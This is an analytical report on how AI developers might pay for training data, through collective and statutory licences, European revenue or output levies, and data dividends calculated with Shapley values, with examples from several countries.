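The Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines in Britain, announced a licence for training generative AI in April 2025. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis, *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, lists it beside licences from the American Copyright Clearance Center and the Swedish music society STIM. STIM launched its licence in September 2025 and called it the world's first collective AI licence for music. In May 2026, Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* still listed the British scheme among those that societies abroad were developing. Neither source gives a price for the British licence or names a customer.

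Copyright Agency has gone further with its own licences, but they don't cover training. Since May 2025, its annual licence has allowed businesses' staff to put licensed news articles into prompts for workplace AI tools. A bank analyst, for example, can paste in a newspaper report and ask for a summary. The company that supplies the tool may not keep the article for its own purposes, and the bank may not use the licence to replace a subscription or to make something it can sell. Copyright Agency planned to add journal articles and other material in mid-2026. In May it was still consulting its members about licences for developing models.

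A bank has good reasons to buy this licence because it operates in Australia, may already pay the same society for photocopying and press clippings, and would be easy to sue. A developer that trains its models in the United States has none of these reasons. APRA AMCOS, the Australian music society, complained to a parliamentary committee in 2026 that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. APRA AMCOS is campaigning for stronger enforcement, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the European evidence is similar. A 2025 survey by the Council of the EU, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's analysis, found that licensing by societies for AI training "remains rare in the EU".

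Developers pay for some material directly, and the British Film Institute counted more than 79 such agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Copyright Agency plausibly attributes developers' lack of interest in broader licensing to the secrecy of training data and their perception that the legal risk is low.

### Denmark's narrow licence and Spain's withdrawn decree

Denmark's Ministry of Culture approved the country's first extended licence covering AI tools on 8 December 2025. The licence went to Tekst & Node, a society for written works, and covers only internal use (Foged, 2026, *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*). Primary schools can use the works in AI tools for teaching, educational institutions can use them for administration, and companies can use them in internal tools. A developer couldn't rely on it to train a chatbot for the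 public. The society offers the terms as supplements to its existing agreements with schools and workplaces. Foged doesn't report the fees or how many customers have signed.

The licence is useful in Denmark because many owners had already opted out of the EU's text and data mining exception. The national broadcaster DR and the newspaper group JP/Politikens Hus had opted out, and the music society Koda and the Danish publishers' association had advised their members to do the same. Companies then needed permission to mine the opted-out works, and the extended licence let them get it from one place.

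Spain tried something more ambitious in November 2024, when it published a draft decree for an extended licence designed for generative AI. It was the first EU country to attempt this, but it withdrew the draft two months later after strong opposition from authors' organisations. The scope of the licence may partly explain the different outcome, since a novelist has much less to fear from a school that uses her book in a lesson than from a developer whose product could write competing novels.

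### India's single licence

On the same day as the Danish approval, India's industry department, the DPIIT, proposed a far more compulsory scheme in a working paper titled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment". According to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not opt out. The department calls the licence mandatory, but it is a statutory licence in the sense used here, because no owner or society could refuse it.

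Developers would pay a new central body called CRCAT a share of their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. They would owe nothing until they commercialised a model. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* notes that the obligation would also be retrospective, covering companies that had already trained on Indian works. Owners would have to register their works to be paid.

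The committee behind the paper considered milder options first. AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface* reports that the committee rejected free exceptions because they would weaken the incentive to create, and found both voluntary and extended licensing unsuitable. It favoured statutory licensing but thought the ordinary kind, which India uses in broadcasting, would fail for AI. Storyboard18's *DPIIT releases working paper on copyright and AI* explains that someone would have to identify and pay millions of copyright owners, many in fields without an effective collecting society.

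A central body with a register only partly solves this problem, because owners must identify themselves. A film studio would register its catalogue, but someone who has posted recipes in Tamil for ten years may never hear of the register, and so get nothing for the training data they supply.

The proposal has not progressed. Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of copyright-industry groups, reports overwhelming opposition from the American government, the creative industries and technology companies. Nasscom, India's technology trade association, asked the government to let the licensing market mature before intervening. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reported that a second working paper, promised by February, had not been prepared.

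The Delhi High Court has also weakened the argument for paying. In a case against OpenAI, it held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from many sources, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. A single licence would avoid the cost of dealing with many sources. But if Indian courts decide that developers can train without permission, they will have no reason to pay until parliament passes a law requiring payment.

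### Australia's argument over compulsion

Australia's government ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025, then consulted on how to license training. Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025), a law firm's summary of the consultation paper, describes three options. Keeping voluntary licences would avoid rewriting the law based on guesses about a fast-changing technology, but small developers would still bear the cost of finding copyright owners. A statutory licence would give developers certainty, but they would pay fees that rivals in countries with a free exception might avoid. An extended licence would let owners opt out, but if many did, developers would get less for their money.

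Collecting societies disagreed about these options. Copyright Agency saw no market failure and thought an extended licence for text and images would cost more to run than the extra works were worth. Screenrights, which manages rights in film and television, surveyed its members and supported an extended licence, mainly to help smaller rights owners.

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company would train on Australian work without the artist's control (AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026)). Two months later, an independent senator, David Pocock, released confidential proposals that seemed to conflict with that promise. *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Williams, 2026) describes two of them. Under the first, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train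 on any Australian material whose owners had not digitally protected it. This is closer to an exception that a developer earns by paying other people than to a collective licence. The second was an extended licence, under which deals with collecting societies would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, owners who didn't want their work used would have to opt out.

Australia's government wants investment as well as payment for artists. Nelson Meers Foundation's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws*, a repost of a press report, describes an industry offer of at least $50 billion for data centres and a creators' fund supposedly worth $350 million a year, in exchange for a copyright exemption. OpenAI's policy chief reportedly told *The Australian* that the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia unless copyright rules changed. Dean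 Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price."

Opposition hardened on 19 October, when dozens of rightsholder groups wrote to Albanese asking him to reject both compulsory payment pools and a "vague form" of extended licensing (News/Media Alliance, 2026). The signatories included the Copyright Clearance Center and the international federation of societies that license copying, so some organisations that earn their income from collective licences also opposed a compulsory version. The Digital Creators Coalition sent a similar letter on 2 November.

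On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, notes that the committee did not explain how payment would work. Four days earlier, the law firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict between the two, since a payment scheme assumes that training may go ahead for a price, while the class action would argue that it should never have happened without consent. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

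### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, limits the exceptions a country can make to an author's control over copying. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. This three-step test matters most for statutory licences, because a voluntary licence needs no exception.

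Wolters Kluwer's analysis applies each step to a statutory licence for training:

- A panel of the World Trade Organization has read "special cases" to mean exceptions that are clearly defined and narrow, whereas a training licence might cover almost everything ever published. But many countries let people copy music for private use, which also affects huge numbers of works, so a precisely worded purpose may be enough.
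- A licence that covers only copying for training probably doesn't conflict with normal exploitation, because one work among millions earns almost nothing from training. A licence that also covers a chatbot's answers is harder to defend, since the answers can compete with the work.
- Fair payment can prevent unreasonable harm. But an author who can't refuse has lost more than income, and money may not make up for that if she objects to the use itself.

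The analysis concludes that a licence narrow enough to pass would give developers little legal certainty, and one broad enough to be useful would probably fail. In their letter of 19 October, the rightsholders go further and call the Australian proposals a "clear violation" of Berne and other treaties. Their claim is too confident for proposals without a legal text, especially as both leaked versions include an opt-out.

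One could also argue that the test doesn't apply to training at all. Axhamn (2025), in *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning*, notes that Berne doesn't clearly cover temporary copies, and regards any copies made during machine learning as temporary. This argument seems weak for a large developer, which usually stores and reuses its training set. Under a 1996 treaty statement, storing a work in digital form counts as copying it.

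A government has more freedom to license works by its own authors, because the Berne Convention's minimum standards protect works only outside their country of origin. India could impose a statutory licence on Indian novels with less legal risk than on American ones. A licence limited to Indian works might be enough for a Hindi language model, but a general chatbot also needs foreign text.

### Practical obstacles

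An extended licence under the EU's 2019 directive is valid only in the country that creates it. A developer that wanted coverage across the EU would need up to 27 of them, each with its own collecting society, prices and opt-out list. The EU already has rules for music licences that cover several countries, but official reviews found that nobody had used them to their full potential. Rightsholders also fear that if one country sells permission cheaply and the resulting models are sold everywhere, developers will train there, which is why publishers from Argentina to Poland signed a letter about Australian law.

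A national extended licence can't override the EU's mining exception, so it can cover commercial mining only for works whose owners have opted out of the exception. Suppose a company wants to mine the work of three Danish poets for an internal tool. The first does nothing, so the company can use her poems for free. The second opts out of the exception but not of the extended licence, so the company can use his poems and he gets a share of the fee. The third opts out of both, so the company needs her permission. Poets therefore have to opt out of the exception to get paid, and only a change to EU law could make payment the default for those who do nothing.

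A developer may already have bought rights from a large publisher when it takes out a collective licence. If the collective fee is a percentage of its revenue, the developer will pay again for the same books unless the society gives a discount. Such discounts are possible. Copyright Agency and Australian schools have agreed to leave some website material out of their fee negotiations, although the licence still covers it. For AI, though, the society would need to know which works a developer had already licensed, and developers often keep that confidential.

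A licence to copy songs for training doesn't automatically allow a chatbot to print the lyrics, and no filter can guarantee that a model will never repeat its training text. A developer could therefore pay for a training licence and still lose a case like the Munich one over song lyrics. If the licence covered outputs too, the developer would have more certainty, but owners would lose more control over their main market.

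The Spanish draft required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out, but did not explain how this applied to models already on sale. Retraining a large model from scratch after every opt-out would be extremely expensive. A more workable rule would apply each opt-out to the next training run and continue payments to the author while the old model remained in use. But authors could then end the use of their work only slowly, which weakens the claim that extended licences preserve consent.

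### Consent, price and the authors nobody calls

Rightsholders object to compulsory licensing mainly because it takes away their power to refuse and to set a price. A newspaper that is free to refuse can bargain for links to its articles, exclude its investigations, or turn down a developer it distrusts. Under a statutory licence, it can only collect whatever the tribunal awards. The Digital Creators Coalition also expects compulsory schemes to end the voluntary market, since no developer would negotiate for something the law already provides.

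Australian radio gives this objection some support. Broadcasters there can play recorded music under a statutory licence, and the law has long capped what commercial stations pay at 1% of their revenue. Copyright Agency complains that such caps are out of date and prevent the tribunal from considering what the music is worth. A rate set in 2027 for AI training could look just as outdated a few years later, and whichever side benefited would lobby to keep it.

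The case for collective licensing is that individual bargaining can't reach most authors. Suppose it costs a developer €50 to find an author, agree terms and send a payment. For two million authors, that comes to €100 million before paying for any of the work. If a typical author's work is worth only €5 to them, the developer won't make a deal. Copyright Agency makes this point in defending the schools' licence, which pays people for whom direct licensing would be too costly and complex.

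This reply is a good argument for collective licensing but a much weaker one for taking away the right to refuse. Large publishers and record companies can already negotiate, so compulsion mainly takes away rights that they use. An extended licence with a simple opt-out would leave them free to make their own deals while covering authors whom developers don't contact. Its main weakness, which the Australian consultation paper identified, is that the owners with the most valuable catalogues are the most likely to opt out, and what remains may be worth little to a developer.

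Technology might also make individual deals cheaper. Wolters Kluwer's analysis favors voluntary contracts run through shared digital infrastructure, with machine-readable terms and automatic records of use. It notes that online advertising systems already process billions of tiny transactions a day. Such a system could handle new articles and live look-ups by chatbots, but would do little for writing that developers have already copied.

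## How would a levy on AI providers work?

A levy is a rate multiplied by a base, such as a provider's annual revenue in Europe. At a rate of 1%, a provider with €500 million of European revenue would owe €5 million a year. The amount doesn't depend on which works the provider trained on, so nobody has to identify the authors before collecting it, but somebody has to decide separately who gets a share.

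Several European levies are under discussion, but none is law and most have no rate yet.

### The precedent of copying devices

European countries have long used levies to compensate rightsholders for copying that nobody can monitor. In 1965 West Germany began charging the makers of tape recorders because collecting societies could not check what music people recorded at home. The EU's 2001 copyright directive lets countries allow private copying if rightsholders receive fair compensation. Many countries raise the money through charges on devices such as smartphones and hard drives. Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, cites these charges as a precedent for an AI levy.

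An importer typically pays a fixed sum per phone and adds it to the price, so people who never copy anything pay too. Collecting societies then divide the money using sales figures, broadcasts and surveys, since nobody knows which songs people copied. The EU's highest court ruled in *Padawan* (2010) that a country can't charge indiscriminately for devices that businesses clearly don't use for private copying. A company whose model analyzes X-rays could similarly object to an AI levy that funds novelists.

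Creators also lost control under device levies. Where the law allows private copying, a songwriter can't stop a fan from copying an album at home, but she gets a little money from the levy on every phone. Most of the AI proposals offer creators a similar exchange.

### Training runs, output or revenue

A legislature could charge for each training run, perhaps according to how much text the developer used. This would tie the levy most closely to the actual use of the data. According to a state government paper published by Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, the German states' joint broadcasting commission called for something similar in 2025, a statutory payment for content used in training, to help finance journalism. But developers could avoid the charge by training abroad. Paul Keller objects to imposing obligations at training because nobody yet knows what the model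 will earn, and that objection applies here too.

A charge on output would count what a system generates for users in the territory, such as words, images or minutes of music. It would cover free services and apply wherever the system was trained. But output varies enormously in value. Five hundred words of a contract can save an hour of a lawyer's time, yet they would be charged the same as five hundred words of spam. A fixed charge also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. A charge of €0.10 per million tokens is 1% of the price of a model that costs €10 per million, and 10% once the price has dropped to €1.

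A charge on revenue adjusts to prices automatically, and companies already report their revenue to auditors and tax offices. It is harder to apply when the model is only part of what a customer buys. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a €20 office subscription and raises the price to €23, the levy could apply to €23, €3 or something in between. If the company adds the assistant for free to stop customers leaving, a levy on AI sales collects nothing.

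### Mistral's offer

In the *Financial Times* in March 2026, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, proposed that AI companies pay a levy on revenue in return for protection from liability for training on material that anyone can open online. The levy would apply to every company that sells AI models in Europe, "reflecting their use of content publicly available online" (Tech.eu, *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe*, 2026). The money would go into a central European fund for new content and the cultural sectors.

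Press reports usually give the rate as 1% to 1.5%, but Mensch's article doesn't specify one, as ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* notes. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators* attributes the figure to the news agency AFP and describes the base as revenue from AI model sales in Europe.

Mistral has an interest in the plan. Mensch complains that American and Chinese companies train at home under looser copyright rules, or none, while European developers face a patchwork of rules. A levy on all providers that sell in Europe would also charge those rivals, and legal protection is worth most to a company that trains in Europe.

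The fund wouldn't pay individual creators for the use of their work, as ITPro notes. A novelist could presumably apply for a grant whether or not the training data included their books. Mensch wants ordinary licensing to continue for uses beyond training, so a newspaper could still charge AI providers for chatbots that look up its articles.

### Open Future's more detailed version

In November 2026 Open Future, the think tank where Paul Keller works, set out a fuller mechanism in *Sharing the Value of AI training*. It consulted AI developers, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, but takes sole responsibility for the result.

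A company would owe the levy if it commercially supplied access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content, wherever the company was based or the model was trained. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund. In exchange, owners could no longer use Article 4 opt-outs to keep publicly available content out of training.

Material behind a paywall or login would stay outside the scheme, and its owners could license it or refuse. The same would apply to live look-ups by chatbots. Research would be exempt, and so would developing and releasing a model under an open-source licence. ETH Zurich and EPFL could therefore publish Apertus without owing anything, but a cloud company that sold access to Apertus in the EU would have to pay.

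The fund would give most of its money to creators and rightsholders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. It would give a fixed share to institutions that look after public material, including libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

Open Future doesn't specify a rate or the size of each share. It also hasn't settled how to count "deemed model access", which presumably means a company's use of its own model inside its own product, where there is no separate sale. This is the same problem as with office subscriptions, and a large part of the levy's revenue could depend on how it is resolved.

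The levy's base has narrowed since 2025. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) described a levy on revenue from AI systems and other services built on models trained on public information. Under that wording, a start-up that bought model access and built a translation service on it might have had to pay on its own sales, even though its supplier had already paid. A levy on model access alone would avoid charging for the same use twice, but it would raise less at the same rate.

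Legally, the payment would be a remuneration claim, which would entitle creators to money but not let them refuse the use of their work. Creators couldn't waive the claim, so publishers couldn't make new authors sign it away. Treating the payment as part of copyright law would probably avoid the unanimous vote that an EU tax generally needs.

### Charging for what the model produces

In *Win-Win* (2025), Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposes freeing AI training from opt-outs, source lists and upfront payments. He argues that the EU's approach of making payment a condition of lawful training is likely to impede AI innovation. Providers would instead pay when they bring finished generative products to market.

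He argues for payment largely because AI systems learn to imitate human work and then take over part of the market for it. He adds that human art is valuable to society in ways machines can't replace, because artists live under the conditions they criticise and can break with earlier styles. If those are the reasons for paying, the money could support anyone now trying to earn a living from writing or music, whether or not their work was in the training data, for instance through the social and cultural funds that collecting societies run. Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, also favours a levy that would return part of the profits from generative AI to artists.

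Senftleben's substitution argument is strongest for illustrators and songwriters and weakest for people who answered programming questions on public forums. They contributed to the models too, but few of them were selling their answers.

The German government has proposed its own charge on output in its reply to the European Commission's copyright consultation. According to *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026), the news agency dpa reported the contents on 27 November, but the government hadn't published the reply by the next day. Providers would pay when their systems generated text, music or video in the EU that competes with human work. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had said earlier that month that the charge would apply even if no particular work was recognisable in the output.

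Hubig's reasoning begins with the trouble authors have in court. An author usually can't prove that a model learned from her book unless the model reproduces part of it. Even then, the law of another country may apply to the training. In GEMA's case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. But when a system generates a song for someone in Germany, EU law governs that act, wherever the developer trained the model.

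The collecting societies would distribute the money, but only to rightsholders who let developers train on their work for free. Anyone who refused could still negotiate a licence, as Warner Music and Universal Music have done with AI music companies (Schwarzkopp 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). Refusing would also become easier, and rightsholders could check whether a developer had complied. The government warns that new rules could make the underlying models more expensive or less available in Europe.

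Neither Schwarzkopp nor Cornelißen reports a rate or a unit of measurement for the levy. It is also unclear which AI output competes with human work. Cornelißen thinks an advertising slogan or a generated picture plausibly does, but finds it completely unclear whether code or a list of software tests would count. Providers that classify their own output have a reason to count as little of it as possible as competing. An independent check would require somebody to look at what people asked their chatbots to write.

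### The Parliament's "5 to 7%"

Some reports of the European Parliament's work mention a fee of 5% to 7% of AI companies' global turnover. Axel Voss, the German member in charge of the file, suggested it in the explanatory statement to his June 2025 draft (European Parliament, 2025). He wanted a flat fee to apply immediately, until the EU passed a permanent solution. The figure remains in the explanatory statement to the committee's final report, but Parliament doesn't vote on explanatory statements.

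The resolution the European Parliament adopted in March 2026 sets no levy rate. The draft called on the European Commission to "immediately impose a remuneration obligation" on providers. The adopted version only asks it to examine whether there is a way to pay for past uses where no licensing market could yet develop. It also rejects a flat-rate licence, another significant change from the draft according to Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026). In its reply, the Commission promises to explore measures that make licensing easier and doesn't mention a levy.

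Voss's figure had few committed defenders, even among those who would have benefited. Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), an alliance of German creators' organisations, called the idea "bold but legally ambiguous". Open Future objected that Voss hadn't specified whose revenue he meant or from what activity. This is a serious gap because a search company or office software maker earns most of its revenue from products that existed before generative AI.

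### One company under three designs

Suppose an American company earns €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion in the EU. It sells access to its models, mostly to programmers and offices, and generates 100 billion answers a year for EU users. A fifth of those answers are articles, pictures or songs of the kind that people sell.

The company then makes its chatbot free, with advertising. Its EU revenue is still €2 billion, but only €500 million now comes from selling access. It still generates 100 billion answers, but three-fifths of them now compete with human work.

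For Open Future's design, the table uses the 1.5% rate from reports on Mistral's proposal. For the German design, it uses an invented charge of €1 per thousand competing answers. For the fee in Voss's explanatory statement, it applies the lower end of the range, 5%, to all of the company's turnover.

| Design | Base | Owed when the company sells access | Owed when the chatbot is free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
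| Open Future | EU revenue from model access | €30 million | €7.5 million |
| German government | Competing output in the EU | €20 million | €60 million |
| Voss | Worldwide turnover | €500 million | €500 million |

A legislature could set the rates behind the first two rows at any level, so the amounts matter less than how they change from left to right. Under Open Future's design, the company pays four times as much when it sells access as when it relies on advertising. Under the German design, it pays three times as much with the free chatbot as when it sells access. A programming tool would therefore do better under the German design, and a free song generator under Open Future's.

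Rules on "deemed" access could remove much of this difference. If the free answers would have cost users €1.5 billion at the company's normal prices, Open Future's levy could count that sum as revenue, and the company would owe €30 million again. But no customer pays those prices, and the company could reduce the levy by lowering its list prices.

Voss's fee doesn't depend on a company's business model, but its burden depends heavily on where the company earns its revenue. €500 million is a quarter of this company's EU revenue, and at 7% the fee would take more than a third. A company that sold only in Europe would pay just 5% to 7% of its European revenue. The fee also couldn't be adopted widely, because five jurisdictions each charging 5% of worldwide turnover would together take a quarter of this company's total revenue.

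The easiest levy to defend is one on European revenue from model access, provided that it also covers free and bundled products. It tracks what providers earn more closely than a levy on the number of answers would, and other countries could adopt it without charging twice for the same sales.

### Who would receive the money?

Elena Izyumenko, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, posted a paper on this question in October 2026. Rijo (2026) summarises her argument in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. Politicians often defend payment for AI training as a human right of creators, and the UN's 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights does protect the "moral and material interests" of authors. But authors have often transferred their copyright by contract to publishers, record labels and film studios, so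 stronger copyright can increase those companies' income while the authors receive little or nothing.

Izyumenko also finds a weak point in both a general levy for culture and a separate right to payment for each creator. An illustrator who sold all her rights to a magazine in 2015 would get nothing from a training licence, because the magazine would collect the fee. A cultural fund like Mensch's might give her a grant, but she would have no claim to one. A personal right to payment would guarantee her something, but she would share the money with millions of others, and a payment of a few euros might cost more to process than it is worth.

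The EU's highest court ruled on this division for photocopying levies in *Reprobel* (2015), when it held that Belgium couldn't give publishers half of the compensation if nothing obliged them to let authors benefit. The 2019 copyright directive then allowed EU countries to give publishers a share again. Christophe Geiger, a law professor who wants to replace the AI opt-out with a statutory payment made directly to authors, points to existing schemes that split the money equally between authors and producers, according to Infojustice.

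Open Future's guaranteed share for authors follows this tradition. If the fund collected €100, gave €20 to libraries and open knowledge projects, and let collecting societies keep 10% of the rest to cover their costs, €72 would remain. Authors would be guaranteed half of that, €36, and publishers and labels would receive the other €36. Neither Schwarzkopp nor Cornelißen mentions a reserved share for authors or money for libraries in the German plan. Both plans would give the collecting societies new income to manage. Cornelißen notes that they have an interest in this and that Robert Staats, a director of the German writers' society VG Wort, outlined a similar payment for output a year earlier, as his personal opinion.

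The share for institutions is harder to fit into copyright law. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the EU's highest court accepted an Austrian rule that sent half of a levy on blank media to social and cultural institutions, as long as those institutions actually benefited the people entitled to compensation. A pension fund for musicians would meet that condition, but funding an online encyclopaedia's servers probably wouldn't, so this part of the fund may need a separate legal basis.

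Including Wikipedia still makes practical sense, because few of its editors would register with a collecting society for a few cents a year. Giving the project a fixed sum would be cheaper and would help keep the articles online. Keller has also argued for spending some of the levy on public AI infrastructure, which would benefit the people who wrote the data when they use AI. Open Future's summary of its new proposal doesn't list such infrastructure among the fund's recipients.

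A fund with no record of what went into each model also needs another way to divide money among creators. Device levies divide it according to sales and broadcasts, which favours people who are already popular. A model may have learned more from a thousand obscure gardening blogs than from one bestselling novel, but a fund that used sales figures would pay the novelist.

### Giving up the right to refuse

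Many creators object to a levy, as they do to a statutory licence, because it takes away their power to refuse. Initiative Urheberrecht wants German law to require permission before developers train on protected works or use them to run generative systems. It supports a payment for output, but only in addition to that permission. The European Parliament also insists that rightsholders must stay free to decide whether to license their work to AI systems and at what price.

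Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a blog post from a supporter of levies, discusses a Dutch language model trained on news archives with the publishers' agreement. The publishers receive no money upfront, but they are due half of the model's licence revenue. Because GPT-NL has so far lagged behind its competitors on benchmarks, the post describes their share as half of "next to nothing". A contract also can't bind large developers that refuse to sign one. Under a levy, creators would give up the power to refuse individual developers in return for a share of the revenue of all of them.

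As with compulsory licensing, this answer is more persuasive about small creators than about record companies, which can already license their catalogues to successful developers. So GPT-NL's poor prospects don't show that consent is worthless. The GPT-NL example also supports Izyumenko's worry, since the Dutch authors' union says it is still unclear whether the journalists who wrote the licensed articles will receive anything.

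Open Future would instead let owners keep their work out of the scheme by putting it behind a paywall or login. This works for a newspaper with subscribers, but a poet who wants everyone to read her work and no company to train on it would have to either restrict access to her poems or accept the levy.

The German plan would let her publish openly and refuse training, but she would then lose her share of the money. That is hard to justify if the levy is meant to compensate for competition, since machine-written poems compete with hers whether or not she agreed to training. The rule makes more sense if the money is a reward for giving permission, and Cornelißen thinks the government wants to make giving permission attractive to small rightsholders.

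Opting out now can't remove the poet's work from existing models, so a scheme could pay her for past uses and let her refuse future ones. The Parliament's resolution comes closest to this. It calls for both payment for past uses and respect for refusals, but doesn't specify who would pay or how much.

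## How would a data dividend be funded and shared out?

The European levies would mostly pay creators and cultural institutions, whereas a data dividend would pay the public at large, including people who have posted nothing online but restaurant reviews.

Designers of a data dividend have to decide how to raise the money and how to pay it out, and they can change either decision without changing the other. For example, a tax on chatbots could fund equal cheques, better schools or a payment calculated for each person. Early proposals mostly had problems with the payout, while those from 2026 have more problems with the funding.

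### Newsom's speech and the first designs

On 12 February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for consumers to "share in the wealth that is created from their data" (Fortune, 2019). He meant the personal data that companies collect, such as searches and purchases, not text that people publish. He had asked aides for a proposal, but according to KQED he did not indicate whether it would be a tax, a refund to customers or something else.

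The *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020), by an informal group of scholars called the California Data Dividends Working Group, proposed a tax on companies' "data dependence", meaning how far their business relies on collecting and storing user data. The money would go to things such as education, public wifi and savings schemes, not to individual cheques. The group argued that data gets its value from being combined. A company can learn a lot about what other people will click on from a hundred million search histories, but almost nothing from one person's. The group also feared that a market in personal data would push poor people into selling their privacy.

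The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, published a version that would charge the most data-dependent companies per user. California adopted neither plan. A per-user tax also fits today's AI badly, because a language model learns from people who may never have used it.

### Paying people what their data is worth

Many supporters of a data dividend assumed that a person whose data helped more should get more. The usual way to calculate each person's share is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing what a group has produced together.

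Suppose Ana and Ben each own a Welsh dictionary, and Chloe owns a large collection of translated sentences. A company can build a translation program worth $600 from Chloe's sentences and either dictionary. The second dictionary adds nothing. The Shapley value imagines the three people joining one at a time, credits each with the value their arrival adds, and averages the results over every possible order:

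| Order of arrival | Ana adds | Ben adds | Chloe adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Ana, Chloe, Ben | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Ben, Ana, Chloe | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Ben, Chloe, Ana | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Chloe, Ana, Ben | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| Chloe, Ben, Ana | $0 | $600 | $0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | $100 | $100 | $400 |

In symbols, if v(S) is the value of what a group S can build, person i's Shapley value is the average of v(S and i) − v(S) over all orders of arrival, where S is whoever arrived before i. A simpler method would pay each person what the company would lose if that person dropped out. Chloe would then get $600 and the other two nothing, even though the program needs one of their dictionaries.

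Bax (2019), in *Computing a Data Dividend*, found fast ways to calculate exact Shapley values for two simple kinds of prediction, one that chooses the most common answer among similar past cases and one that takes a vote among the most similar examples. The formulas group the orders of adding data that give the same result, so a computer doesn't have to check each one.

Nobody has a comparable shortcut for language models. To find out exactly how a model would differ without someone's writing, a developer has to retrain it without that writing. The full calculation requires a model for every possible combination of contributors, or 2ⁿ models for n contributors. Ten contributors require 1,024 models, and fifty require more than a quadrillion.

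Approximations reduce the number of training runs, but not by enough. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) samples 64 random orders and retrains a small stand-in model for each combination it needs. According to *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025), good approximations need a number of combinations that grows roughly as n log n, where n is the number of contributors. That paper covers cases with a few contributors who have large datasets, such as hospitals. For a billion people who have written something online, n log n would be tens of billions of training runs.

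Even with unlimited computing power, the payments would depend on choices that look like technical details. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends*, simulated dividends on ten datasets, including loan applications, medical records and product reviews. They estimated how much worse a prediction model would become without each record. Some records made the model worse, so the researchers needed a rule for turning negative numbers into payments:

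- When they raised every score by the same amount, so that the lowest became zero, payments were nearly equal wherever each person had supplied one record.
- When they paid for the size of each effect, helpful or harmful, or paid nothing for harmful records, inequality rose sharply. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone gets the same and 100 means that one person gets everything, some results were around 80. American incomes scored 39.1.

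Paying people according to the size of their data's effect on the model also gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman in an income dataset. Most rules produced very unequal payments for product reviews because a few people write most of them. The estimates of each person's effect were far less reliable for a neural network, the type of model used in chatbots. Their correlation with the effects measured by retraining was 0.24, compared with 0.93 for the simplest type of model.

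Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, tried a version of the Shapley value that lets the designer choose whether to emphasise what a record adds to a small training set or to a large one. The most valuable record improved accuracy by 7.34 percentage points with the emphasis on small sets, and by 0.7 with the emphasis on large ones. Either emphasis is legitimate, so a government could change someone's estimated value tenfold by choosing one over the other.

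These experiments used small datasets and simple classification tasks, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to a chatbot. But valuing each person's data separately is probably harder to justify for a larger model, because each person's contribution shrinks as the dataset grows. Vincent and Hecht cite a mathematical result that equal shares approximate Shapley values fairly well when no single example can change a model much, so equal payments may be close to what the full calculation would produce.

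Individual payments would also reward cheating. Bax warns that people would submit false data or slightly altered duplicates. In the Welsh example, a fourth person who copied Ana's dictionary would collect $50, and Ana's and Ben's shares would each fall from $100 to $50. This would be a much bigger problem now than in 2019, because a chatbot can write a million plausible forum posts.

Vincent and Hecht prefer to value the data of large groups. If all Californians joined ten data coalitions, an exact Shapley calculation would need only 1,024 training runs. Each coalition would still have to decide what to do with its share. It could divide the money among its members by a rule of its own or spend it on something they all use.

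### A fee of $0.001 per word

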